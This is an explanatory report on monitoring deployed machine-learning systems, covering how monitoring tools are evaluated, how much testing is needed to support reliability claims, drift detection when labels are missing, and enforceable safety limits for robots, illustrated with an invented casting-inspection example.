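Of the 94 sources in the review, 16 describe practice and 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Naveed and colleagues checked how those approaches and tools had been evaluated.

| Evaluation reported | Academic sources | Gray literature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| In live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
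| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

The 24 offline or controlled evaluations consist of 22 tests on stored datasets and two user studies. Tests on stored datasets can show whether a monitor detects known failures, but not whether a busy operator will respond to the alarm or how many false alarms the monitor will raise under future conditions.

Most of the 45 sources without an evaluation are vendors' websites, where companies don't normally publish test reports. Some of these vendors may have tested their tools and kept the results private. The academic sources have a much better record, and a third of them report an evaluation in live use. But a factory buying a monitor will mostly choose among the products on the vendors' websites.

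The vendors' websites instead give adoption figures. Coralogix claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise reports monitoring more than 10 billion model outputs. These figures show that the tools run and that customers want them. Sentry makes a claim about results, reporting that incidents get resolved 20–30% faster, but Naveed and colleagues count this among the claims without a formal evaluation.

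The review doesn't support a general figure for how many failures monitors catch in use, or how quickly. The nine evaluations in live production should be the best evidence, but Naveed and colleagues neither list all nine nor pool their results. The four they cite as examples are a framework for models used in public policy, a data-checking platform called Data Sentinel, LinkedIn's system for monitoring the health of its models, and Anthropic's filters against attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. An average over these would mean very little, since a good result means something different for a data checker than for a chatbot filter.

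The evaluations in the review mostly report technical quantities such as detection accuracy and delay, and rarely what happened to the people or the business that depended on the system. Even when business results improve after a monitor is installed, this is only indirect evidence that the monitor helped, because something else may have caused the improvement.

The review's counts also need some caution. Naveed and colleagues searched only the first 200 Google results, and they didn't grade the quality of the sources or check their claims. They record 30 participants for NIST's workshops, far fewer than NIST reports. Their 94 sources include the NIST report, the focus groups and the survey of 91 practitioners, so the agreement between the review and those studies is partly the same evidence counted twice.

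None of these surveys and reviews can establish whether monitoring prevents harm. That would require comparing similar systems with and without a monitor and counting the failures that reached customers in each group. Naveed and colleagues recommend an easier step, which is to introduce faults on purpose. The factory could dim the lamp or feed in castings it knows are cracked, then time how long it takes someone to find the cause. They also suggest reviewing a sample of the cases that raised no alarm.

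## How much operation is needed to show that a system is reliable

A factory can check a model's decisions by re-examining castings the model has passed, but finding no errors in a sample of 20 proves very little. The sample size needed depends mostly on how rare the errors are. A few hundred checked cases can reveal a rise in common errors, but no test fleet can collect enough evidence before release about errors as rare as road deaths.

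### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This is the rule of three: after $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. (This doesn't mean that the rate is below the bound with 95% probability. To say that, one would also need to know how plausible each rate was before the test.)

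Suppose inspectors in the invented casting cell cut open 300 castings, drawn at random from those the model passed, and find no cracks. The upper bound on the share of shipped castings that are cracked is then 1%. One cracked casting in the sample would raise it to about 1.6%.

To show that an inspection model lets through at most 2% of defective castings, engineers must test it on about 150 defective castings, and it must catch them all. Only defective castings count as trials, so if one casting in 100 is defective, inspectors must examine some 15,000 to find enough. Engineers could save time by testing the model on 150 castings they already know are cracked, but those cracks may be the easiest to see.

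*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often failures will happen. Tests that look for faults favour difficult cases, but estimating the failure rate requires cases in the proportions found in real use. A tester can reweight difficult cases to match those proportions only if they are already known.

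The simple calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same, and that the results are judged correctly. Zhao points out that 2,000 dependent observations can hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones. Castings from one batch of metal tend to share their faults, so the factory might learn little about the next batch from inspecting 300 of them. If the inspectors overlook a quarter of the cracks, the 1% bound becomes 1.3%.

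### Deaths per mile

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. If each mile is a trial, the rule of three gives $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, though fleets have driven far more since.

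Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for more demanding claims and for less serious events, all at 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

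The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, and even a car twice as safe as the average human driver would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. A realistic test therefore has to allow for some deaths, which is why the other figures in the first column are so much larger. Those figures grow as the gap between car and human narrows. If the cars were 5% better instead of 20%, the 11 billion miles would become 215 billion. The human rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

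Crashes are frequent enough to count within a few years. But inferring a low death rate from a low crash rate assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't show before release that driverless cars are safe, at least in terms of deaths and injuries.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers debated this question for aircraft software long before driverless cars. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still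 take 114 years on average, and a single failure gives a very poor estimate of the rate. Butler and Finelli noted that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten copies.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from a different direction. Take an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees $t_0$ hours without a failure. For this observer,

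$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and a 1 in 11 chance of running another 10,000. It would need to run for a billion hours without failure to have a 50% chance of running another billion.

Repairing faults during the test doesn't make the required reliability achievable in a practical time, because the frequent faults show up first and each later repair improves reliability less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in another program and found that it would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but that finding the last of those faults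 would take about 340,000 years.

Other kinds of evidence offer limited help. If a company's development method has produced ten good systems out of ten, the same sort of calculation gives a one in 12 chance that the next one will fall short. Versions of a program written by separate teams tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the product, which may not match the actual product.

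Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. In their short 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they rejected this reading and said that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt was now whether the simulation matched real operation and whether the software that checked the answers could be trusted.

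Their 1993 paper also describes avoiding the problem by designing the whole installation so that it doesn't need such a low failure rate from complex software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, assessors could not assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability the installation needed had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

### Adding evidence from before the test

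Engineers usually know something about a car before it goes on the road, so an observer with no prior opinion is an artificial case. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference to take that knowledge into account.

The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. Many probability distributions fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim being tested. If the claim is that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the worst case assigns the remaining 10% probability to the car being only just more dangerous than a human driver, because that is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect by driving it.

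The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour and needs odds of 19 to 1 to reach 95% confidence. The test only has to slightly more than double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles.

Fewer miles are needed because of the prior belief. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, so the driving alone is weak evidence that a car is safer than that. The argument therefore depends on the evidence for the 90% prior belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing that evidence from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by established methods, as well as from simulations and the record of similar systems. A 90% belief is reasonable for a car with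 an independent emergency brake, but much harder to justify for a car whose safety depends on one large learned model.

Once deaths have occurred, the method also requires more miles than the classical calculation. After 43 deaths, an assessor with the same 90% belief would need about 79 billion miles, rather than 5 billion, to support a death rate 20% below that of human drivers.

Both calculations treat miles as independent and the failure rate as constant. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines the case where the assessor doubts these assumptions. In its model of a classifier inside a driverless car, failure-free operation at first raises the worst-case confidence, but after a while more of it lowers that confidence, eventually towards zero, because a very long run without failures may only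 mean that conditions stayed easy. Salako and Muhammad also found that a failure log that doesn't separate false alarms from missed hazards can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

### Spot checks for common errors

Common errors are far cheaper to study. Suppose the camera model judged 95% of castings correctly when the factory installed it, and the factory wants to know whether accuracy has fallen to 92%. Inspectors label a random sample of recent castings and count the model's mistakes. The factory accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if accuracy is still 95%, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if it is 92%. The sample size it needs is

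$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.05\times 0.95}+0.842\sqrt{0.08\times 0.92}}{0.08-0.05}\right)^2 \approx 383.$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Kalra and Paddock used the same two values to get 11 billion miles. The sample sizes differ so much because a test has to run until it has produced enough errors to compare, and 383 castings already produce about 19 errors at the old accuracy and 31 at the new one. The factory investigates if the inspectors find 27 or more errors.

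Checking about 380 castings takes an afternoon or a week, depending on the test, but harder questions require many more. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% takes about 3,100. If the original 95% was itself estimated from a sample, detecting a fall to 92% takes about 830 castings from each period. Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. If 1% of castings are defective, a model that passes everything is 99% accurate. To detect a fall from 95% to 92% in the share of *defects* caught, the inspectors need about 380 defective castings, so they must check about 38,000 castings in total.

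In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose tests of this kind for medical models, with a tolerance that the user sets in advance. The alarm should go off only if performance has dropped by more than that tolerance. A factory that accepts 94% but wants to detect a drop to 92% would need about 960 castings. Dolin and colleagues also warn that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients. If a group makes up a tenth of a sample of 380, its performance must be judged from only 38 cases.

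### Checking repeatedly

The 5% false alarm rate applies to one check. If the factory draws a new sample every month and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. Retesting one growing sample each time new castings are added also inflates the rate, and a factory that does this indefinitely will eventually get a false alarm.

One correction is to divide the 5% among the 12 checks, so that each has a false alarm rate of about 0.4%. This keeps the yearly rate below 5% but raises the monthly sample from 383 castings to about 720.

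A sequential test allows the factory to look after every casting. The statistician Abraham Wald developed tests of this kind during the Second World War. The inspector starts with a score of 1 and updates it as follows:

- After a mistake by the model, multiply the score by 0.08/0.05, which is 1.6.
- After a correct verdict, multiply it by 0.92/0.95, which is about 0.97.
- Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

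If accuracy is still 95%, these multipliers average exactly 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one coin and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding 20 coins, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the inspector continues. If accuracy is 92% from the start, the alarm comes after about 400 castings on average.

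The test's weakness is that the score falls while the model is doing well. After 1,000 castings at 95% accuracy, the score will typically be near 0.001, and a later drop in accuracy then takes much longer to detect. An engineer can prevent this by never letting the score fall below 1, which turns the test into a form of CUSUM chart. Dolin and colleagues report that researchers have also used CUSUM charts to track drift in medical AI. The chart reacts faster, but it is certain to raise false alarms in the long run, so the engineer sets the threshold according to the average interval wanted between them.

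A confidence sequence is the equivalent for estimates. It gives a range for the error rate after every casting, and with 95% probability *all* of the ranges contain the true rate, provided the rate is constant. It can be built by keeping a score of this kind against every possible error rate and discarding each rate whose score reaches 20. Each range is wider than an ordinary confidence interval, but the guarantee holds whenever the inspector decides to stop. Outside auditors can use the same methods, for instance to check fairness as decisions come in.

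### What an update does to the evidence

Each of these calculations applies to one version of a system in one kind of use. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they used the version of the software that the claim covers, and each version needs some road testing of its own. The reason, which Littlewood and Strigini gave in 1993, is that a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the old one.

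Discarding all the old evidence after every small change would be wasteful, though. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many new miles an assessor needs if there is reason to think the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death, and the claim is again that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no new miles. One who is 99% confident of this needs another 19 million miles without a death, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million.

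The last figure is larger than the 69 million the old version needed because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met its design target, but has only an indirect belief about the new one. A longer record for the old version doesn't always help. In the worst case, it suggests that the old version was exceptionally good, which doesn't raise confidence in the new one if the new one might be worse.

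Some industries have rules for carrying evidence over. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a recommendation that software in the two highest safety classes of a general industrial standard should have a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience with different equipment, and detailed records of even minor changes. With no failures in those million hours, the rule of three would give an upper bound of three failures per million hours, far above the rates required for airliners. The annex containing the underlying statistical model was controversial and under revision at the time.

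Another approach, proposed in *R-BED* (2026), is to keep a register of which evidence depends on which part of the system, so that an update invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed part. In the casting cell, a new camera model would invalidate the samples of missed cracks but not the speed tests of the separate safety controller. The proposal's examples are hypothetical and don't model the cumulative effect of many small patches. In one, a patch to a chatbot's standing instructions leaves all the evidence valid. This seems optimistic, since Zhao notes that even rewording a request without changing the task can alter a language model's behaviour.

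How often a company updates its model therefore limits what it can show. If the foundry makes 5,000 castings a week and 1% are defective, the model sees about 50 defective castings a week. If it catches all 50, the upper bound on its miss rate is 6%, and meeting the 2% requirement takes three weeks without a miss. If the foundry refits the model every Monday, no version runs long enough to meet the requirement on its own record. The foundry can instead run each new version on a stored set of labelled castings and compare the results with the old version's. If the new version does at least as well, that is a good reason to believe it is no worse on castings like those.

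## What can be inferred when the right answers are missing

The sample sizes above apply only if somebody can tell which of a model's answers were wrong. But the right answers often come late or not at all, so companies watch the data they do have, such as the pictures, the model's scores and the share of parts rejected. These data can show that something has changed, but the company must also know what kind of change it was to tell whether the model now makes more mistakes.

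*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why labels are missing. Sometimes there are too few experts to produce them. Some labels arrive much later, as when a court uses a model to predict reoffending and has to wait years to learn whether the prediction was right. Others never arrive. For example, nobody can observe how a patient would have done on the treatment the doctor didn't choose. In the invented casting cell, inspectors can find out whether a part is cracked by cutting it open, but then the factory can't sell it.

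### Three kinds of drift

Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift by what changes and what stays the same.

- In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but any given input has the same chance of each answer as before. For example, the factory makes more castings with a rough surface, and rough castings crack as often as they always did.
- In *label shift*, the frequency of each answer changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same. In flu season more patients have flu, but flu looks the same as it did in summer.
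- In *concept drift*, the relation between inputs and answers changes while the inputs stay the same. If a customer decides that small pits now count as defects, the pictures don't change at all, but some of the right answers do.

Label shift also changes what can be inferred from an input. When defects become rarer, a suspicious mark is more likely to be harmless, even though defective and sound parts each look as they did before. Real changes can combine all three kinds of shift.

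### What a drift test compares

A drift test compares a recent sample with a reference sample, usually from the training or test data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one quantity at a time, such as the brightness of each picture. For each brightness level, it compares the shares of reference and recent pictures that are darker, and it finds the largest gap between them. It then calculates how often chance would produce a gap that large if nothing had changed. If this would happen less than, say, 5% of the time, the monitor raises an alarm.

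Another common measure, the population stability index, sorts the reference values into ten equally full bins. If $q_i$ is the share of reference values in bin $i$ and $r_i$ is the share of recent values, the index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} (r_i - q_i)\ln\frac{r_i}{q_i}.$$

By convention, an index above 0.2 raises an alarm regardless of sample size, so small samples can cause false alarms. With 50 recent pictures and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an index of about 0.18 on average, compared with about 0.045 with 200 pictures.

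Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on census records that had not drifted. The stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200, and on none with 300. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged at most 0.4 false alarms in 30 days, which is surprisingly low, since a 5% false alarm rate should give about 1.5 even for a single quantity. A detector that raises few false alarms isn't necessarily good, since maximum mean discrepancy raised hardly any but missed nearly all the drift that Singh introduced.

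Even when the data really have changed, the model may be working as well as before. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website whose logs suddenly show fewer visits from younger users, which sets off an alarm on a model that predicts which customers will leave. The same alarm could have different causes that call for different responses. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger customers behave, they need to refit the model. If a change in the data format has corrupted the logs, they need to repair the logs.

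*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a monitor for calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match what happens. The monitor detects any change in calibration, so an alarm can also mean that calibration has improved.

The absence of an alarm also proves little. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, built a simulator from a survey of mental health in the technology industry and used it to test a model that predicts who has sought treatment. The model relied mostly on people's answers about whether their condition interfered with work. Over 20 steps, the researchers halved the strength of the link between that answer and treatment, without changing the inputs. The model's precision, the share of the people it flagged who had sought treatment, fell from 0.78 to 0.69. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the three most important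 inputs never raised an alarm. A measure covering all 22 inputs raised an alarm six times in the first ten steps and eight times in the last ten, so it gave no clear sign that the model was getting worse.

The experiment guaranteed this outcome, because the drift was pure concept drift and the monitors measured only inputs. It shows that a model can fail this way but doesn't measure how often models do.

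### Why no method works for every kind of drift

A better drift test wouldn't solve this problem. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that knowing exactly how inputs and answers were related in the test data, and exactly which inputs occur in use, isn't enough to work out an arbitrary model's accuracy in use. That is possible only if assumptions about the drift leave just one possible relation between inputs and answers in use.

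The proof starts with two accounts of the right answers, A and B, that both fit everything the person knows. Some parts are more likely to be defective under A, while others may be more likely to be defective under B. The proof then considers a model that passes the first group and rejects the second. Wherever the accounts differ, this model is more likely to be wrong if A is true, so its error rate is higher under A than under B. But the unlabelled data are the same under both accounts, so any method of estimation would give the same answer, and that answer would be wrong under at least one of them.

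Suppose the casting camera's model rejects every part on which it sees a certain mark and passes the rest. In the test data, half the parts were defective, and the mark appeared on 90% of the defective parts and 20% of the sound ones. The model was therefore right 85% of the time, and 55% of the parts had the mark. In use, only 27% of parts have the mark.

Suppose first that only the mix of inputs has changed. A marked part is then as likely to be defective as it was in the test data, which is 45 times in 55, or 82%. An unmarked part is as likely to be sound as before, 40 times in 45, or 89%. The accuracy is now

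$$0.27\times 0.82 + 0.73\times 0.89 \approx 0.87.$$

Now suppose that only the defect rate has changed, so the mark still appears on 90% of defective parts and 20% of sound ones. If the new defect rate is $d$, then

$$0.9d + 0.2(1-d) = 0.27 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = 0.1,$$

and the accuracy is $0.1\times 0.9 + 0.9\times 0.8 = 0.81$.

| | Test data | In use, if only the mix of inputs changed | In use, if only the defect rate changed |
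|---|---|---|---|
| Parts with the mark | 55% | 27% | 27% |
| Defective parts | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Rejected parts that are defective | 82% | 82% | 33% |
| Passed parts that are defective | 11% | 11% | 1.4% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 87% | 81% |

The factory can't use unlabelled pictures to tell these cases apart, because both produce 27 marks per 100 parts. More pictures would only make the 27% estimate more precise. The case with the higher accuracy is worse for the customer, who receives about eight times as many defective parts per hundred. If concept drift is also possible, for example because a new kind of crack leaves no mark, the same 27% is compatible with any accuracy.

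Knowledge from outside the data can sometimes settle which explanation is right. If the foundry has just repaired a faulty mould, a lower defect rate is the natural explanation. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, use this idea to separate real changes in a population from faults in the software that prepares the data. They reproduce each kind of change on old data with known labels and measure its effect on the model. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two generally improved the estimates of current performance.

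### Estimates that rely on the model's confidence

Researchers have also looked for assumptions that hold often enough to be useful. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, made thousands of altered copies of labelled picture sets by changing backgrounds, colours and angles. The more a copy differed from the training data, the less accurate the model was on it, with a rank correlation of about −0.91. They fitted a straight line to this relationship and used it to predict accuracy on real pictures. For one set of digits it predicted 26% and the actual accuracy was 25%, but for another it predicted 50% and the actual figure was 64%.

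Garg and colleagues used the model's confidence instead. They set a threshold so that the share of test pictures with confidence below it equalled the known error rate, then used the share of new pictures below that threshold to estimate the new error rate. On most of their datasets, the estimate was off by less than six percentage points on average. When the new pictures showed subtypes of objects missing from the training data, it was off by 7 to 18 points. Confidence predicts errors poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kamnitsas and Mobarak I. (2026) note in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that deep networks tend to be overconfident, and their tool corrects for this separately for each class.

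### D3M: disagreement between models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) addresses the easier task of raising an alarm when accuracy has fallen, without estimating by how much. Its method, D3M, uses the fact that many slightly different models can fit the same training data. If these models agree on a new input, the training data probably determine the answer, but if they disagree, the deployed model's answer may be a guess.

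1. *Train.* The developer builds the model so that its last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single one. The average of this range gives the model's normal answer, and random draws from it stand in for the answers of slightly different models.
2. *Calibrate.* The developer takes a batch of familiar inputs, makes many sets of draws and counts how often each set disagrees with the model's normal answers. The highest of these disagreement rates goes on a list. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
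3. *Deploy.* The monitor calculates the same figure for each batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the figure is higher than, for instance, 90% of those on the list.

The last two steps need no labels, and the monitor doesn't need the training data once the model is in use. An older method called Detectron does need the training data then, and it also has to refit models during monitoring. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two methods on three datasets where models were known to get worse, with false alarm rates of about 10%. The table shows how often each method detected the problem from a batch of 10, 20 or 50 inputs.

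| Dataset | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Newly collected photographs of objects | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

D3M's main advantage is therefore convenience. Its results also varied a lot between runs, which Nguyen and colleagues call a shortcoming. The 69% for heart patients has a standard deviation of 33 points. On a set of hospital records, D3M seldom raised an alarm over several years in which the data changed but the model's performance hardly did. A drift test can't be relied on to avoid such false alarms. When the researchers added older patients and performance fell, D3M detected the drop, as did all the other methods they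 tried.

The mathematical guarantee covers an idealised version of D3M for yes-or-no questions. It assumes that the correct answer for any input hasn't changed, so it doesn't cover concept drift. Even under this assumption, the method can fail however much data it has. If the alternative models already disagree with the deployed one as much on familiar inputs as on new ones, the monitor detects real deterioration hardly more often than it raises false alarms. A more accurate model makes this less likely.

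In the casting cell, D3M might well react to a new alloy with an unfamiliar surface. But if a new kind of crack looks just like sound metal, all the alternative models will pass it, so D3M will have no disagreement to detect.

### The suitability filter

Most monitors treat a model as fine until the data suggest otherwise. The suitability filter that Pouget and colleagues propose instead withholds approval until the data suggest that accuracy has not dropped by more than a chosen margin.

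1. The developer sets aside some labelled data and fits a small second model to it. This second model estimates the chance that the first model's answer is right, based on 12 features of its output, such as its confidence and the gap between its top two choices.
2. The second model makes these estimates for the labelled test data and for the user's unlabelled data. The average over each set is an estimate of the accuracy on that set.
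3. A statistical test starts from the assumption that accuracy on the user's data is lower by more than the margin. If the estimates make this implausible, the verdict is "suitable". Otherwise it is "inconclusive", which can mean that the model is worse or that there was too little data.

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on satellite images, online comments and microscope images of cells. Nearly 29,000 of the runs used satellite images, with the margin set to zero. In about 8,400 of these, accuracy had fallen by more than three points, and the filter never returned "suitable". It made some mistakes when the fall was smaller. When accuracy was more than three points higher on the user's data, it returned "suitable" over 80% of the time. These are good results, but they are weaker evidence than 29,000 independent runs would be, because all the runs combine the same three trained models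 and 46 slices of data.

The filter works only if the second model's estimates are as reliable on the user's data as on the developer's. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that they can't otherwise guarantee a limit on wrong approvals, and that the method isn't designed for label shift.

The casting example shows why. If the second model is given only whether the camera rejected or passed each part, it learns that rejections are right 82% of the time and passes 89% of the time. When the share of rejected parts falls to 27%, its accuracy estimate rises from 85% to 87%, and with enough parts the filter returns "suitable". If the share fell because the defect rate changed, the true accuracy is 81%, so the filter has approved a model whose accuracy dropped by four points.

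To correct errors in the second model's accuracy estimates, Pouget and colleagues suggest that the developer periodically collect a small labelled sample from a user. Suppose the margin is three points, and the labels show that the second model overestimates accuracy by two points on the user's data but estimates it correctly on the test data. The developer then tightens the margin to one point. Pouget and colleagues left this correction out of their main experiments because such a sample may not be available.

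### Labelling a random sample

A company with labels for a random sample of recent cases can measure accuracy directly, whatever kind of drift has occurred. In the casting example, inspectors who cut open 50 random parts should find about 15 defective ones if the mix of inputs changed, and about five if the defect rate changed. Measuring accuracy to within a few percentage points takes several hundred parts, as with the spot checks described earlier.

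Unlabelled data can reduce the number of human labels needed. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library that combines a few human labels with many automatic ones. Suppose an automatic checker estimates that the camera is wrong on 13% of this week's parts. Inspectors check a random sample and find that the true error rate is six points higher than the checker's estimate for the same parts, so the corrected estimate for the week is 19%. The human labels remove the checker's bias, and the checker makes the result more precise if its verdicts mostly match the inspectors'. The library can repeat this for every batch while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, provided each batch contains enough human labels.

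Dolin and colleagues argue that statistically valid monitoring should be standard for medical AI. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release, and they describe current monitoring as manual and sporadic. They propose a test for whether the data have changed, in addition to the performance test described earlier. If performance has dropped, the hospital would look for the patient groups where it dropped most.

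In their scheme, a detected change in the data triggers the performance test. If a hospital checks only the inputs for changes, concept drift like that in the simulation by Lafrance and colleagues would never trigger that test. Dolin and colleagues use labels in their own test for concept drift, so a hospital that follows their method needs some labels even when the inputs look normal. Dolin and colleagues treat the shortage of labels as an open problem. Hospitals can use substitutes, such as billing codes or 30-day readmission in place of 90-day readmission, but these add errors and can become less reliable over time.

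Reviewing only the cases that the model flagged saves money, but it leaves the model's missed defects unchecked. In the casting cell, inspectors can examine the parts already in the reject bin and learn how many good parts the factory throws away. They learn nothing about the defective parts that the model passed. If a new kind of crack leaves no mark, inspectors could check every rejected part for a year without finding one.

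The factory can still check rejected parts more often than passed ones if it weights the results by each group's share of all parts. Suppose the defect rate has fallen to 10% and inspectors open 200 rejected parts and 200 passed ones, each chosen at random. The model was right on about 33% of the rejected parts and 98.6% of the passed ones. Averaging the two gives 66%, which is far too low, because only 27% of all parts are rejected. The weighted figure is $0.27\times 0.33 + 0.73\times 0.986 \approx 0.81$, the true accuracy.

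Companies often have to use old records in which past decisions determined which cases got labels. A bank, for instance, learns whether an applicant repays only if it granted the loan. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) presents a method that corrects for both this problem and covariate shift. On intensive-care records, it tracked the true error more closely than methods that corrected for only one of the two. The correction assumes that the recorded features explain which cases got labels, and such corrections can't recover anything about a type of case that nobody labelled.

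Random sampling doesn't make the right answers arrive sooner, either. An inspector can cut open a casting today, but a prediction that a patient will die within two weeks takes up to two weeks to check. Lafrance and colleagues also simulated a monitor that received the right answers and raised an alarm when precision fell by more than five points. When the answers arrived immediately, the alarm went off after about ten days. When they arrived a week late, it took about 17 days, and when they arrived a month late, there was no alarm during the five-week simulation.

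## Limits that can be proved or enforced while a robot runs

A factory without labelled data can't tell how often its camera model is wrong, but it can still enforce limits while the robot runs, such as a lower speed when the gate is open. Engineers prove that the simple mechanism behind the limit works, without proving anything about the learned model.

### Stops and force limits

The simplest limit is a stop that cuts the power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a Siemens study, describes the company's reference design for an emergency stop. A button signals a safety computer, which opens two heavy switches, either of which can cut the power alone. The calculated rate of dangerous failures is 7.35 per billion hours, or one in about 15,500 years.

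Nobody could confirm such a rate by running the system, so engineers calculate it from the known wear of each part, the share of faults the system detects in itself, and the chance that one cause disables both switches. This works because the parts are simple and have known failure rates, unlike a neural network. The figure leaves out design mistakes, such as putting the button out of reach.

A force limit allows the robot to touch a person but not to hurt them. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the resulting speed limit as

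$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r}+\frac{1}{m_h}},$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the greatest permitted force, $k$ is the stiffness of the contact, and $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the moving masses of the robot and the body part. The formula treats the contact as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision, so a heavier arm has to move more slowly.

Engineers can also measure the force of a collision. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, drove a robot arm into a force gauge ten times at each of five speeds. They set speed limits of 50 millimetres a second near the head and 100 near the hands for their task, which was tightening screws on an engine block. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 requires such measurements, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*.

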